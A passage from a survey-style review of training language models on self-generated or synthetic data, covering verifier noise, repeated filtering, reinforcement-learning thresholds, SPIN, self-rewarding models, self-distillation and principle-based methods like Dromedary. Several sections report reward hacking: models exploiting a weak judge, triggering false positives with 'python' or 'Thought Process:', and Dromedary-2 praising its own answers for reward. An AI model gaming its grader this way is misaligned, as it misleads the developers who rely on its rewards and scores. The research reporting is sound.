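| 14B | 63.87 | −5.61 | 1.79 |
| 32B | 70.25 | −1.98 | 3.07 |

One-word grading worked best for the 7B model but made the larger models' data worse. Reasoning before grading gave smaller, steadier gains to all but the smallest model. With a suitable grading method, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. For Qwen2-72B, three grading methods had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately, and keeping only answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points.

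The gap depends heavily on the task. On short trivia questions, it stayed below 1 point for Qwen2 models of every size, up to 72B. Song and colleagues argue that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, which should be easier to check than to solve, the 7B model gained nothing from filtering its answers. The 72B model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and 25.8% of the solutions it kept were right. A small model may therefore be unable to filter its own answers even on a task where checking should be easy.

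When one model graded another's answers, a larger grader increased the gap and a larger writer reduced it, probably because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to spot. Llama 3 selected summaries poorly, which shows that a stronger grader isn't always better, although it selected them by probability instead of grading them explicitly.

Later work complicates the result on facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with further training. After the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original ones fell sharply, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

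So a gap can exist for facts a model has seen only a few times. The two papers also differ in that Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own, which it may find more convincing. Recognition was also unreliable after the team replaced a fact with a new version. Models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct. A filter based on such a model would let outdated answers through.

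### Repeated filtering with a biased verifier

A filter may stop helping after repeated use. When Song and colleagues repeatedly filtered and retrained Qwen1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models solved more problems when given a few attempts but fewer when given many, a sign that their answers had become less varied. This happened when a 72B model graded a 7B model's answers, but not when the answers were checked against an answer key. The 7B model had settled on some wrong answers that the grader accepted.

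Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out where repeated filtering leads in linear regression, where the model is a vector of coefficients θ. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a generated point (x, y) if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where r sets how strict the verifier is and σ_c allows for noise. After each round, the student learns from the accepted points and generates new ones.

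If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the student converges to θ_c, whatever the true coefficients are, and a stricter filter makes it converge faster. In early rounds the filter can help, because it removes random errors caused by the small original dataset. But a biased verifier also pulls the student towards its own estimate, so the gains eventually stop and may reverse.

This theory predicts gradual change, whereas Feng's predicts a sharp threshold. Tests on handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images, keeping the 10% that a separate network rated most realistic. Its error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse, and retraining without a filter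 made the images much worse.

A filter can cause model collapse if it favours a narrow set of examples. Qiao and colleagues studied institutions, such as hospitals, that can compare generated data only with their own records. In their model, the filter keeps the samples closest to a local ideal, and the variance shrinks to zero even if the institution keeps all its earlier data, which would prevent collapse if there were no filter.

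Stricter filtering can hurt even when the filter is perfectly accurate. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows in another regression model that a tighter threshold leaves fewer examples and can reduce their variety. If the generator's output has little randomness, the accepted examples are mostly ones it already got right, so the student has little to learn from them. SelfCodeAlign had a similar limitation because its filter dropped every task the model could not solve.

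### The threshold in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdicts become rewards, and a common method reinforces the answers that score above the average for their prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found that the direction of learning depends on a single number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. These are the φ and ψ of the breakdown point. In the simplest version of the theory, the share of wrong answers p changes over time according to

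dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

This requirement is weaker than Feng's because it does not depend on the model's initial error rate. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6, which is enough even for a model that is wrong 90% of the time. The model samples new answers after each update, so a small advantage for right answers can accumulate. But the model must give some right answers for training to reinforce.

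Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and reversing some of the test verdicts at random:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Pass@1 after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
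| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The results changed direction near J = 0, as predicted. False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J, and the formula offers a likely explanation. The untrained model was wrong 87% of the time, so with a false-positive rate of 70%, most rewards went to wrong answers. This made σ larger, and according to the formula, learning would start at less than half the speed.

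The theory also predicts that noise with a positive J slows learning but does not lower the final accuracy. The experiment could not confirm this because it ended after two passes through the data, with the noisy runs still behind. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version, and with that penalty the theory predicts that noise does lower the final accuracy.

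### How much noise training tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a finer range of noise rates. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and scored it on 90 others by the average share of tests passed. In the main sweep, they reversed every test result for all the answers to some prompts. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the noise-free run's 89.0 at noise rates up to 20%, 2 points below it at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%.

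These differences are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Reversing a whole group is also a mild kind of noise. It teaches the model the exact opposite of the right lesson for that prompt, but at a noise rate of q the average lesson keeps 1 − 2q of its strength, which is still 40% at 30% noise.

Errors that affected answers separately did more harm. The table gives the best score in each run, most of them from only one or two repetitions:

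| Source of errors | Best score |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| 10% noise, one test reversed for all answers | 89.3 |
| 10% noise, all tests reversed for all answers | 89.1 |
| 10% noise, all tests reversed for one answer | 86.4 |
| 10% noise, single results reversed | 85.4 |
| A 30B model predicts the test results | 87.1 |
| A 4B model predicts the test results | 70.4 |

The untrained model scored 48.7, so every kind of reward helped. Part of the gain may have come from better formatting, because the model always lost points for failing to put its code in a marked block, regardless of the noise.

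The two model judges are closer to what a developer without tests would use. Both accepted over 90% of the right programs, but the 4B judge let more wrong ones through. The model trained with the 4B judge had a score that peaked early and then fell, while its rewards from the judge kept rising. This suggests the model was learning to write programs the judge would accept rather than correct ones, though a single run cannot prove it.

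### Errors that a model can exploit

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, but false positives that the model can learn to trigger are dangerous.

They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". Pass@1 on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean verifier. In another experiment, by Zhao and colleagues, a model judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase introducing reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the phrase "Thought Process:".

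J can miss this danger because it averages over the model's current answers. Suppose a judge rejects nearly all wrong answers but always accepts those that begin with a certain phrase. If the model rarely uses the phrase, J is close to 1. Once training makes the phrase common, the judge accepts almost everything and J falls towards zero. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

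Different types of verifier tend to make different errors. When programs that compare a final answer with a key make errors, they mostly reject right answers in unusual formats, which is the less harmful mistake. Model judges tend to accept wrong answers. On one mathematics test, a model judge accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of right ones, which still gives a J of about 0.5. The answer key itself can also be wrong. As more of the model's own typical mistakes were included in the key, accuracy fell steadily, but training did not collapse.

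### Open-ended instructions

No test can check the answer to a request such as "write a speech for my sister's wedding", so a model has to grade it. Davidson and colleagues call the difference between judging and producing this kind of work an aesthetic gap, and note that it is hard to measure objectively. Developers can still estimate φ and ψ by having people label a sample of the model's answers, as Humpback's team did with 250 pairs. The grader must still accept good answers more often than bad ones. The noise sweeps are a less reliable guide here, because a model judge's errors are not random. For example, it may favor long answers or markdown, which the model it grades can easily exploit.

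The grading criteria can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment in which a judge scored answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited items that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge prevented this. But judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts, so better grading could not make up for a rubric that omitted much of what makes an answer good.

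These risks are smaller when a developer filters a dataset only once. The model writes all its answers before the grader scores them, so it cannot adapt to the grader's mistakes, and the student shifts only to a limited extent towards answers the grader scores highly. Yi's result suggests that the student will drift further towards such answers over many rounds. A grader accurate enough for one round of filtering may therefore be too inaccurate for repeated training.

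Occasional outside checks can help. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model used the majority vote of its own answers as the reward, a method that often collapses. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers selected those problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random.

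## From SPIN to on-policy self-distillation: repeated training on a model's own outputs

A model can train on its own answers repeatedly, with each new version writing the answers for the next round. To improve this way, it needs some information about which answers are better. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers tried getting that information from a teacher's preferences, reference answers, grades the model gave its own answers, and the predictions of a copy of the model that was given the solution. The earlier methods clearly raised chat scores. Researchers designed the later ones to improve reasoning, and those gains have proved smaller and less dependable than they first appeared.

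### Zephyr: learning from GPT-4's preferences

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, supplied the starting point for SPIN and popularised the training method that followed, although they did not use the model's own outputs. They first trained Mistral-7B on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a mixture of models, all graded by GPT-4. For each prompt, they took the highest-graded answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

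This second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning that minimises

L = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] )

Here y_w is the preferred answer to prompt x, y_l is the rejected one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before this stage, and σ is the logistic function. The constant β controls how far the model moves from π₀, and the team set it to 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

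The team tested each stage separately:

| Training of Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| UltraChat only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| UltraChat, then imitation of the top-graded answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

Training the model to imitate the answers GPT-4 preferred made it worse, while contrasting those answers with rejected ones raised its MT-Bench score. The gain on AlpacaEval was well within the standard error of 1.2 points. DPO failed without the first training stage because the model never learned the chat format and kept printing template markers.

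After three passes of DPO, the final model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama2-Chat-70B, which is ten times its size. But the final model remained much weaker than proprietary models in mathematics and coding. GPT-4 graded both the training data and the test answers, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it may favour models trained on its own judgments.

### SPIN: preferring reference answers to its own

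Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, asked whether a model could improve without GPT-4's preferences. Their method, SPIN, started from a version of Zephyr that had been through only the first stage. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model answers prompts from UltraChat. The team used 50,000 of them.
2. Training makes the dataset's reference answer more probable relative to the model's own answer. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the reference answer as y_w, the model's answer as y_l and the previous round's model as π₀.
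3. The new model writes the answers for the next round.

One prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer includes a disclaimer about having no current data and then suggests buses. The model's answer gives precise percentages for cars and public transport. Training on this pair directly trains the model against giving such figures, which ordinary tuning on the reference answer would do only indirectly.

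SPIN raised the model's average on a public leaderboard of knowledge and reasoning tests from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78. It did this with answers the model had already seen, whereas further ordinary tuning on UltraChat left the scores flat or lowered them. On both measures, the SPIN model was comparable to one trained with DPO on about 62,000 extra GPT-4 preferences.

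The quality of the reference answers limits how much SPIN can improve a model. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss reaches its minimum only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the reference answers. At that point the two are equally good on average, and training the model to prefer the references no longer improves it. Progress slows as the model approaches this limit.

Those reference answers also came from a teacher. Chen and colleagues describe them as human, but GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote UltraChat. The disclaimer about current data in the Southampton example is typical of a chatbot. So although SPIN did not use GPT-4's preferences, it still relied on a stronger model's answers.

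### Self-Rewarding Language Models: the model as its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, replaced the reference answers with the model's own grades. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, chosen as Humpback's seed examples were. They added 1,630 examples of grading, in which a model had scored answers and its scores agreed with human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

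1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded every answer from 0 to 5, three times, and the program averaged the grades. The prompt awarded points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. DPO trained the model on the highest- and lowest-graded answers, skipping prompts where the grades were equal.

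| Model | Preference pairs in the round | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Wins and losses against the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the human examples | | 9.94 | |
| After one round of self-grading | 3,964 | 15.38 | 55.5% and 11.7% |
| After two rounds | 6,942 | 20.44 | 47.7% and 12.5% |

The second round added almost as much as the first, so this experiment was too short to show where the gains level off, though Yuan and colleagues expect that they eventually would. The model's grades also came to agree better with human rankings, so the second round had a better judge than the first. A fixed judge cannot improve like this, and repeated training against a biased one makes the model more likely to repeat the judge's errors. But the method doesn't guarantee that a changing judge will become less biased.

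These win rates are not corrected for length. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. Its method has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

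Training also relied on other models. Meta's chat model generated the prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model during training to determine when to stop.

### What feedback adds after a strong teacher

A teacher can write answers or judge them, and if its answers are good enough, its judgments may add little. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with Claude in both roles. One copy of a 7B Llama model trained on Claude's answers to all the prompts. Another trained on Claude's answers to 10% of the prompts, then by reinforcement learning on the other 90%, with Claude's preferences as feedback. The copy trained only on Claude's answers did better, and the feedback stage brought no improvement. A similar experiment with GPT-4 gave the same result.

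This suggests another explanation for Zephyr's gains, which is that the second stage may have made up for a weaker teacher in the first. GPT-3.5 wrote the first-stage answers, and the stronger GPT-4 supplied the preferences for the second. Zephyr's own comparison cannot rule this out, because the top-graded answers that the model imitated came from a mixture of models and no run imitated GPT-4's answers to every prompt.

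The finding means that feedback can look more valuable than it is if the comparison uses answers from a weaker model than the judge. Feedback can still be useful to a developer who has no strong teacher to imitate.

### On-policy distillation: a teacher's prediction for every token

Ordinary tuning on a teacher's solutions has another weakness, which is that the student practises only on text the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation trains on those situations directly. The student writes an answer y to question x, and at each of its N tokens the teacher predicts what should come next, given what the student has written so far (y_<i). The loss is

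L(θ) = E[ (1/N) · Σ D( π_T(· | x, y_<i), π_θ(· | x, y_<i) ) ]

where π_T is the teacher, π_θ is the student, and E is the average over questions and sampled answers. D measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D(π_T, π_θ) = Σ π_T(v) · log[π_T(v) / π_θ(v)]

with the sum running over every possible next token v. Reinforcement learning with an answer key gives one reward for a whole solution, whereas this loss gives the student detailed guidance at every token. The teacher and the student need compatible vocabularies, and the teacher must process new text throughout training.

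By 2026, developers had used versions of the method in several large models, including GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, tested whether the extra work was worthwhile. They used reinforcement learning to train separate experts from one starting model, then taught the experts' skills to another copy of that model. Ordinary tuning used only the experts' successful solutions, and each method had its own learning rate. The table gives the share of the experts' improvement that Qwen3-8B recovered.

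| Skills | Recovered, ordinary tuning | Recovered, on-policy | GPU-hours, ordinary tuning | GPU-hours, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, instruction following and database queries | 98.2% | 97.9% | 25.9 | 383.3 |
| Three kinds of agent task | 99.0% | 99.3% | 18.0 | 415.8 |

On-policy training took 15 and 23 times as long to reach the same accuracy. Most of that time was spent generating the student's answers. The figures leave out the work of generating the experts' solutions, which a developer can do once and reuse across many training runs.

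On-policy training preserved unrelated abilities better. Across four models, scores on tests outside the experts' subjects fell by an average of 2.5 points after on-policy training and 3.6 after ordinary tuning. When 8B experts taught a 1.7B student the agent tasks, the student's other scores fell by 3.3 points with on-policy training and 14.8 with ordinary tuning. However, on-policy training recovered only 73.3% of the experts' improvement, compared with 99.3% for ordinary tuning.

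### How tuned baselines changed the published gains

Many papers had reported a clear advantage for on-policy distillation. Xie and colleagues reran the comparisons from four of them, which introduced Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD. They searched for a good learning rate for both the on-policy method and the ordinary baseline, and trained the baseline on filtered teacher solutions.

| Comparison | Published on-policy lead, in points | Lead after retuning, in points |
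|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

The leads shrank in every case, though those for SKD and TCOD did not disappear. TCOD's ordinary baseline scored 65.7 in the first rerun, compared with 28.8 in the original paper, so most of the published lead was gone even before retuning. Three of the reruns used the same benchmarks to select settings and to report results, which may have inflated the scores of both the methods and their baselines.

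Two routine choices, the learning rate and whether to discard failed solutions, made most of the difference. In the experiments with Qwen3-8B, changing only the learning rate moved the validation score of ordinary tuning by up to 11.3 points. Discarding failed solutions raised ordinary tuning's recovery by 6.5 to 7 points, but on-policy training's by no more than 1.6, probably because ordinary tuning copies every token of a failed solution, while on-policy training uses the teacher only to evaluate the student's text. Comparing the two methods without this filter therefore puts ordinary tuning at a disadvantage.

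### Letting one model play both parts

On-policy distillation normally needs a stronger teacher, but a model can serve as its own teacher if, as teacher, it has help that it lacks as student, such as the solution to the problem.

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried an early version without on-policy training. They showed Llama-2-7B-chat each question with its reference answer, had it write an answer in its own words, and trained it on the result. For mathematics, they kept the new answer only if its final result agreed with the reference. The main benefit was that the model forgot less:

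| Training data | AlpacaEval win rate, original answers | AlpacaEval win rate, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.4 | 66.7 |
| Alpaca | 27.6 | 65.1 |
| Dolly | 22.1 | 61.6 |
| LIMA | 41.3 | 59.4 |

The untrained model's win rate was 66.0, so rewriting mostly prevented a loss and added little. On GSM8K itself, the model scored 29.4 before training, 31.9 after training on the original answers and 34.4 after training on the rewritten ones. Training on Alpaca's teacher-written answers caused a large drop in chat quality in a model that Meta had already tuned. Teacher data can therefore harm a student that already answers better than the teacher.

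*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) combined the hidden solution with on-policy training, under the name on-policy self-distillation. The student sees only the question and writes an attempt. A copy of the same model sees the question and the solution, and predicts each next token of the student's attempt. The loss is the same as before, except that the teacher's prediction becomes

π_T(· | x, y_<i) = π_θ₀(· | x, c, y_<i)

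where c is the solution and θ₀ are the model's parameters before training. The simpler self-distillation that improved code models had no such solution to draw on.

Suppose the question is 17 × 6 and the student has written "17 × 6 = 60 +". It gives "42" a probability of 0.6 and "48" a probability of 0.4. The copy that has seen the solution gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The KL divergence at this position is

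0.95 · log(0.95/0.6) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.4) = 0.33

The update changes each token's raw score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. This difference is +0.35 for "42" and −0.35 for "48". The student never trains on the text of the solution. If the student writes "48" anyway, the teacher must predict what follows a mistake it probably would not have made, so its later predictions may be less useful. Developers also cap each token's contribution so that a few large disagreements do not dominate.

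*Self-Distilled Reasoner* reports better results on mathematics than distillation from fixed solutions, and more efficient use of tokens than reinforcement learning.

### What the hidden solution contributes

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that it helped only in narrow conditions and that much of its effect did not come from the solution.

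Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long reasoning step, and one test varied this setting for the student and the teacher copy. With only the teacher copy in reasoning mode, training raised the models' average on competition mathematics, measured with reasoning on, from 53.5 to 56.2. The average still reached 55.4 when the team removed the solution from the teacher copy's prompt, so that the two prompts differed only in reasoning mode. With only the student in reasoning mode, the average fell to 36.6. With both in reasoning mode, it fell to 50.7, even though the teacher copy had the solution.

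Another test kept the modes the same and varied what the teacher copy saw. The table shows averages over five models for two limits on the length of the student's attempts.

| Material shown to the teacher copy | Attempts of up to 256 tokens | Attempts of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Full solution | 50.5 | 48.6 |
| A different problem and its solution | 48.9 | 48.5 |
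| Final answer only | 45.9 | 44.6 |

With longer attempts, showing the teacher copy an unrelated solution gave about the same result as showing it the right one, and both left the models slightly worse than before. Whether the answer was correct also mattered little. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0 to 39.9 when the teacher copy saw correct whole-number answers, and to 42.2 when it saw wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think's score fell in both cases.

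One explanation is that adding anything to the teacher's prompt changes how the teacher writes. Some prompts also instructed it to use its own reasoning or to reconsider its steps, and the student may have learned that behaviour rather than anything about the problem. Each condition changed the prompt's length, wording and content together, so the experiments cannot separate these causes.

Longer training and longer attempts usually made results worse. The teacher copy and the student disagreed most near the start of an attempt, and training on the first 256 tokens worked better than training on the last 256. The best form of the loss function depended on the model. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence increased Qwen3-4B's drop from 4.4 points to 30.3, but raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's gain from 1.3 points to 3.0.

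On-policy self-distillation failed worst when it came soon after ordinary tuning. It cut the score of a base version of Qwen3-4B that had been tuned on worked solutions from 34.7 to 2.0. The model's answers more than doubled in length, and only 3% still had the required format. The officially released Qwen3-4B, which had been through much more training, fell only from 62.3 to 57.9.

### Low cost, uncertain gains

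The strongest argument for on-policy self-distillation is that it takes little compute. Li and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours above-average answers, using the same problems and 50 training steps for each. The scores are averages on competition mathematics.

| Model | Before training | Self-distillation | GRPO | GPU-hours, self-distillation | GPU-hours, GRPO |
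|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.0 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 0.7 | 114.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 1.1 | 171.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 2.2 | 279.6 |

Self-distillation used less than a hundredth of GRPO's computing time and gave the smallest model a slightly larger gain, but it made the two larger models worse. GRPO did little for those two models, so 50 steps may have been too few for a fair test of reinforcement learning. Much of the difference in computing time comes from the length of the attempts. By default, self-distillation stopped the student after 1,024 tokens, while GRPO allowed up to 24,576 because it needed a finished answer to check.

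The method can also work without correct solutions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself*, gave the teacher copy three of the model's own answers to similar questions, favouring ones the model was confident about. They trained the student on the 20% of questions where seeing these answers changed the teacher's own answer most. Four models gained between 1.0 and 3.2 points on 500 questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. Selecting questions contributed only part of this gain. For Ministral-3-8B, training on all the questions raised the score from 59.9 to 62.7, while training on only the selected ones raised it to 63.1. For Qwen3.5-9B, training on all the questions worked slightly better.

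### Self-written reasoning at low and high effort

*Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Do, Pham and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a model's own reasoning with a larger model's. Its dataset, π², has 922 training questions about long collections of documents, mostly from Wikipedia. A model wrote each question from a table, along with a database query that computes the answer. The researchers kept the question only if a separately written Python program produced the same answer. GPT-OSS-120B then received the documents and the verified answer and wrote the reasoning that leads from the documents to the answer.

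The student was GPT-OSS-20B, which has settings for low and high reasoning effort. It trained on the 120B model's reasoning in one run and on its own reasoning in another. The scores are averages over five tests.

| Training | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.95 | 48.90 |
| Reasoning by GPT-OSS-120B | 42.23 | 53.22 |
| Its own reasoning | 42.35 | 47.46 |

At low effort, the model's own reasoning worked as well as that of a model six times its size. The 0.12-point lead is too small to be meaningful, since the untrained model's average differed by about a point between two sets of runs. At high effort, only the larger model's reasoning helped. Using the model's own reasoning lowered the average slightly, mainly because its score on one test, on US Treasury documents, fell from 37.8 to 29.3.

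Do and colleagues suggest that the 20B model's own reasoning contained nothing new to it at high effort, but that at low effort the same kind of text could teach it to search the documents more thoroughly than usual. The trained models' longer answers, especially at low effort, support this. If they are right, self-written data would mainly get a model to use abilities it already has at higher effort, and going beyond them would require a larger teacher.

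The student also did better when GPT-OSS-120B was given the verified answers. It averaged 43.1 at low effort, compared with 38.3 when GPT-OSS-120B had to solve the questions without them. Discarding the wrong solutions lowered the average to 36.9, the same as with no training. This filter left 673 of the 922 questions, and Do and colleagues think it removed the harder ones, from which the student had most to learn.

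## Dromedary and its successors: written principles in place of a teacher

A developer without a stronger teacher can also describe good answers in writing and have the model follow the description. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built an assistant called Dromedary this way, using fewer than 300 lines of human writing (*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*). Dromedary was more truthful and less harmful than a model trained on Alpaca's data. But it did worse than Vicuna, a model a fifth of its size that had learned from ChatGPT.

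### From sixteen principles to 259,000 answers

The human writing consisted of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. The base model, LLaMA-65B, produced the training data from these in four steps:

1. The model wrote about 367,000 prompts, most of them with the Self-Instruct recipe. For the rest, the researchers listed 20 kinds of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events, and the model invented topics and questions of each kind.
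2. It answered the prompts after reading the principles and worked examples. In the examples, the assistant notes which principles apply before it answers. When a user asks who is president in 2025, for instance, it notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the principles on candour and dated knowledge apply.
3. The team discarded low-quality answers and trained the base model on the remaining 258,878, leaving out the principles, examples and notes.
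4. The trained model's answers were often too short, so the team prompted it to write at length and trained the base model on 358,777 of the longer answers.

The third step is a form of context distillation. The model samples an answer y from p(y | c, x), where x is the prompt and c is the principles and examples, and training then raises p(y | x). The model learns to answer as if c were in its prompt, which frees about 1,800 tokens in every conversation. On alignment tests, the trained model did better than the base model did with the principles in its prompt.

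### Truthfulness and harmlessness

TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to draw out common false beliefs. An answer that says very little can count as truthful, so the test also measures how many answers are both truthful and informative.

| Model | Author of the training answers | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | | 57% | 53% |
| LLaMA-65B with Alpaca's data | text-davinci-003 | 47% | 47% |
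| text-davinci-003 | | 60% | 59% |
| Dromedary before the fourth step | Itself | 74% | 57% |
| Dromedary | Itself | 72% | 61% |
| Vicuna-13B | ChatGPT | 84% | 84% |

Dromedary scored 12 points higher than text-davinci-003 on truthfulness, but only 2 points higher when answers also had to be informative. Much of its lead therefore came from answers that gave little information. Dromedary also scored 69% on a multiple-choice version of the test, higher than GPT-4, but the team used a modified method to rank Dromedary's answers, so the scores may not be comparable.

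When asked to choose the less harmful of two answers, Dromedary was right 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the Alpaca-trained model and 95% for ChatGPT. The test had only about 50 questions, so Dromedary got seven or eight more right than Alpaca. The comparison did not include Vicuna or text-davinci-003. In a separate example, a user asked how to get into someone else's online accounts. Alpaca suggested phishing and malware, while Dromedary and text-davinci-003 both warned that this was illegal.

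When GPT-4 judged answers to 80 general questions, Dromedary beat Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but lost to Vicuna and ChatGPT. It was weakest on knowledge, common sense, writing and role play. Training on longer answers made it better at chat but slightly lowered its multiple-choice scores, which Sun and colleagues call the "verbose tax". The model also sometimes invented information, against its own principles. The team did not test which of the 16 principles mattered.

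### Principles as critiques and rewards

Anthropic had used written principles differently a few months earlier. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer under one of 16 principles and rewrote it. A pretrained model was then fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model chose which of two answers better followed a principle, and these choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Nobody labelled answers as harmful, but the model that wrote the original answers had already been trained on human feedback to be helpful, and the reward also drew on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels of harm. Too much training made the model use stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared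 for". Dromedary, by contrast, started from a base model and applied the principles before answering.

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches in Dromedary-2, which used Llama 2 70B, six worked examples and 31 principles. Its reward model takes a set of principles as input along with each answer, so the researchers could correct unwanted behavior by writing a new principle. For example, when Dromedary-2 learned to earn higher rewards by praising its own answers, they added a principle against self-praise.

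Dromedary-2 scored 7.37 on MT-Bench, against 7.13 for Vicuna-33B and 6.88 for Meta's Llama-2-Chat-70B. It scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning with a reward model, so its lead over Vicuna depended on that step. Sun and colleagues first trained the reward model on 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic and another 160,000 from a Stanford dataset, though they count Dromedary-2 as using no human preference labels. Dromedary-2 was also twice the size of Vicuna-33B and used a newer base model. The model still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

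### Ranking answers by the model that wrote them

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, did without both written principles and a tuned teacher. They assumed that a larger model usually writes a better answer than a smaller one, and that more and better examples in the prompt also help. They had untuned LLaMA models answer 10,000 self-generated questions in five set-ups, ranked here from best to worst:

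1. The 30B model with three examples written by the team, which gave longer and more faithful answers.
2. The 30B model with five examples from an existing prompt.
3. The 13B model with three of those examples.
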